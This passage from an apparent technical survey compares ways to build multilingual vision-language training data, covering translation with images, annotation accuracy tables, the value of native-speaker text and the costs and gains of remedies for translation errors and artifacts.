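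This approach can resolve ambiguous words, but the model may misread the picture. Two expert annotators per language checked samples of the captions. They judged the language correct in at least 95 percent of cases, but the share with correct content varied more.

| Language | Correct content | Correct language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 99.6 |
| French | 79.2 | 96.4 |
| German | 92.0 | 95.2 |
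| Italian | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| Spanish | 96.8 | 100 |

The low English score shows that many content errors did not come from translation. Some came from the automatic transcripts, and others from the model's mistakes about the picture. Differences in how strict the annotators were may also explain part of the gap between languages, since the two French annotators agreed with each other less often than the others did.

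Counting was the worst problem in the question-answering part of the data. About 40 percent of the answers that involved counting had the wrong number, and annotators corrected them all by hand. The published ratings leave these questions out.

Baiamonte and colleagues had the model translate the questions themselves without the picture, because they treated each question as complete on its own. Many questions are, but "Is she holding an umbrella?" becomes ambiguous when the translation passes through a language without gendered pronouns. Showing the translator the picture would be most useful for questions like this one.

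Showing the translator the picture mainly reduces translation errors. Even a translator that interprets the picture perfectly may choose the most common word every time. It can add details missing from the English text only if it is allowed to, and Baiamonte and colleagues did not allow this.

### Collecting original text

Text by native speakers avoids translation errors and artifacts and includes what those speakers choose to mention. King's experiment gives some idea of how much it helps. The table shows the percentage of original reviews whose star rating a model predicted correctly, depending on the training text it had in that language. Guessing would score 20 percent.

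| Language | None | Translated | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.7 | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| French | 37.9 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| German | 35.9 | 46.5 | 58.1 |
| Spanish | 37.6 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| Japanese | 30.7 | 39.6 | 54.3 |
| Chinese | 35.2 | 37.2 | 45.8 |

Original text scored between 7 and 15 points higher than translated text. This gap overstates the harm from translation, because the models had only about a fifth as many training examples in each translated language, and because reviews by Japanese customers differ in content from translated reviews by customers elsewhere.

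Amazon customers had already written these reviews and chosen the ratings. Ready-made questions and answers about pictures are rare, so someone has to write both. If a Korean speaker could write and answer one question a minute, matching GQA's 943,000 questions would take about 15,700 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work. Ten thousand questions would take about a month, not counting any checking.

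A smaller set of original text may be enough to supplement translations. In the text-only work on TransWebEdu, adding a small share of ordinary web text late in training clearly improved the model's French. Developers can't assume the same gain for visual questions, but the result suggests that they could train mostly on translations and use original text toward the end.

The best use of a budget also depends on the language. In the later retrieval experiments by Buettner and colleagues, machine-translated captions worked almost as well as native ones in German but much less well in Japanese, so the case for paying native writers is stronger for Japanese.

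### Comparing and combining the remedies

The results in the table come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Remedy | Main target | Reported result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing original and round-trip text | Artifacts | 2.04 points higher on translated questions, 0.39 lower on original English | Translating the training set twice |
| Tagging the mixture | Artifacts | 1.91 points higher on translated questions, 0.24 lower on original English | The same, and a marker on every translation |
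| TEA | Artifacts | 2.4 points higher on original text in eight languages, without pictures | 11 percent more data and 0.38 percent more parameters |
| Similar vectors for originals and translations | Differences in language and origin | Mostly gains of 0.4 to 2 points on original reviews | Pairs of originals and translations in training |
| Repetition and copying filters | Failed translations | Changes of less than half a point in fine-tuning | Inspecting 2,000 sentences per language |
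| Less weight on mistranslated words | Translation errors | Better retrieval than earlier methods | Back-translations and extra layers in training |
| Rephrasing by a language model | Errors and awkward wording | COMET up from 0.746 to 0.829 | A language model rewriting every translation |
| Translation with the picture | Ambiguous words | Correct content in 79 to 97 percent of captions | A vision-language model and human correction |
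| Original text | Errors, artifacts and missing content | 7 to 15 points better than translations for reviews, with more examples | Native writers |

Some of these methods need little computing. Fine-tuning with TEA took about an hour on two graphics processors, though Yu and colleagues warn that larger models and data sets would need more. Correcting the balance of a model's answers, as Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre did for language inference, requires no new training, but it depends on correct answers that developers normally do not have.

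For translate-test, mixing is the obvious first choice because it is simple and hardly affects English results. For translate-train, a developer could filter out failed translations, rephrase the awkward ones and finish with whatever original text is available. Combining these steps may gain less than the sum of their separate gains, as in TD-MML, where translated captions added little once the model had translated questions.
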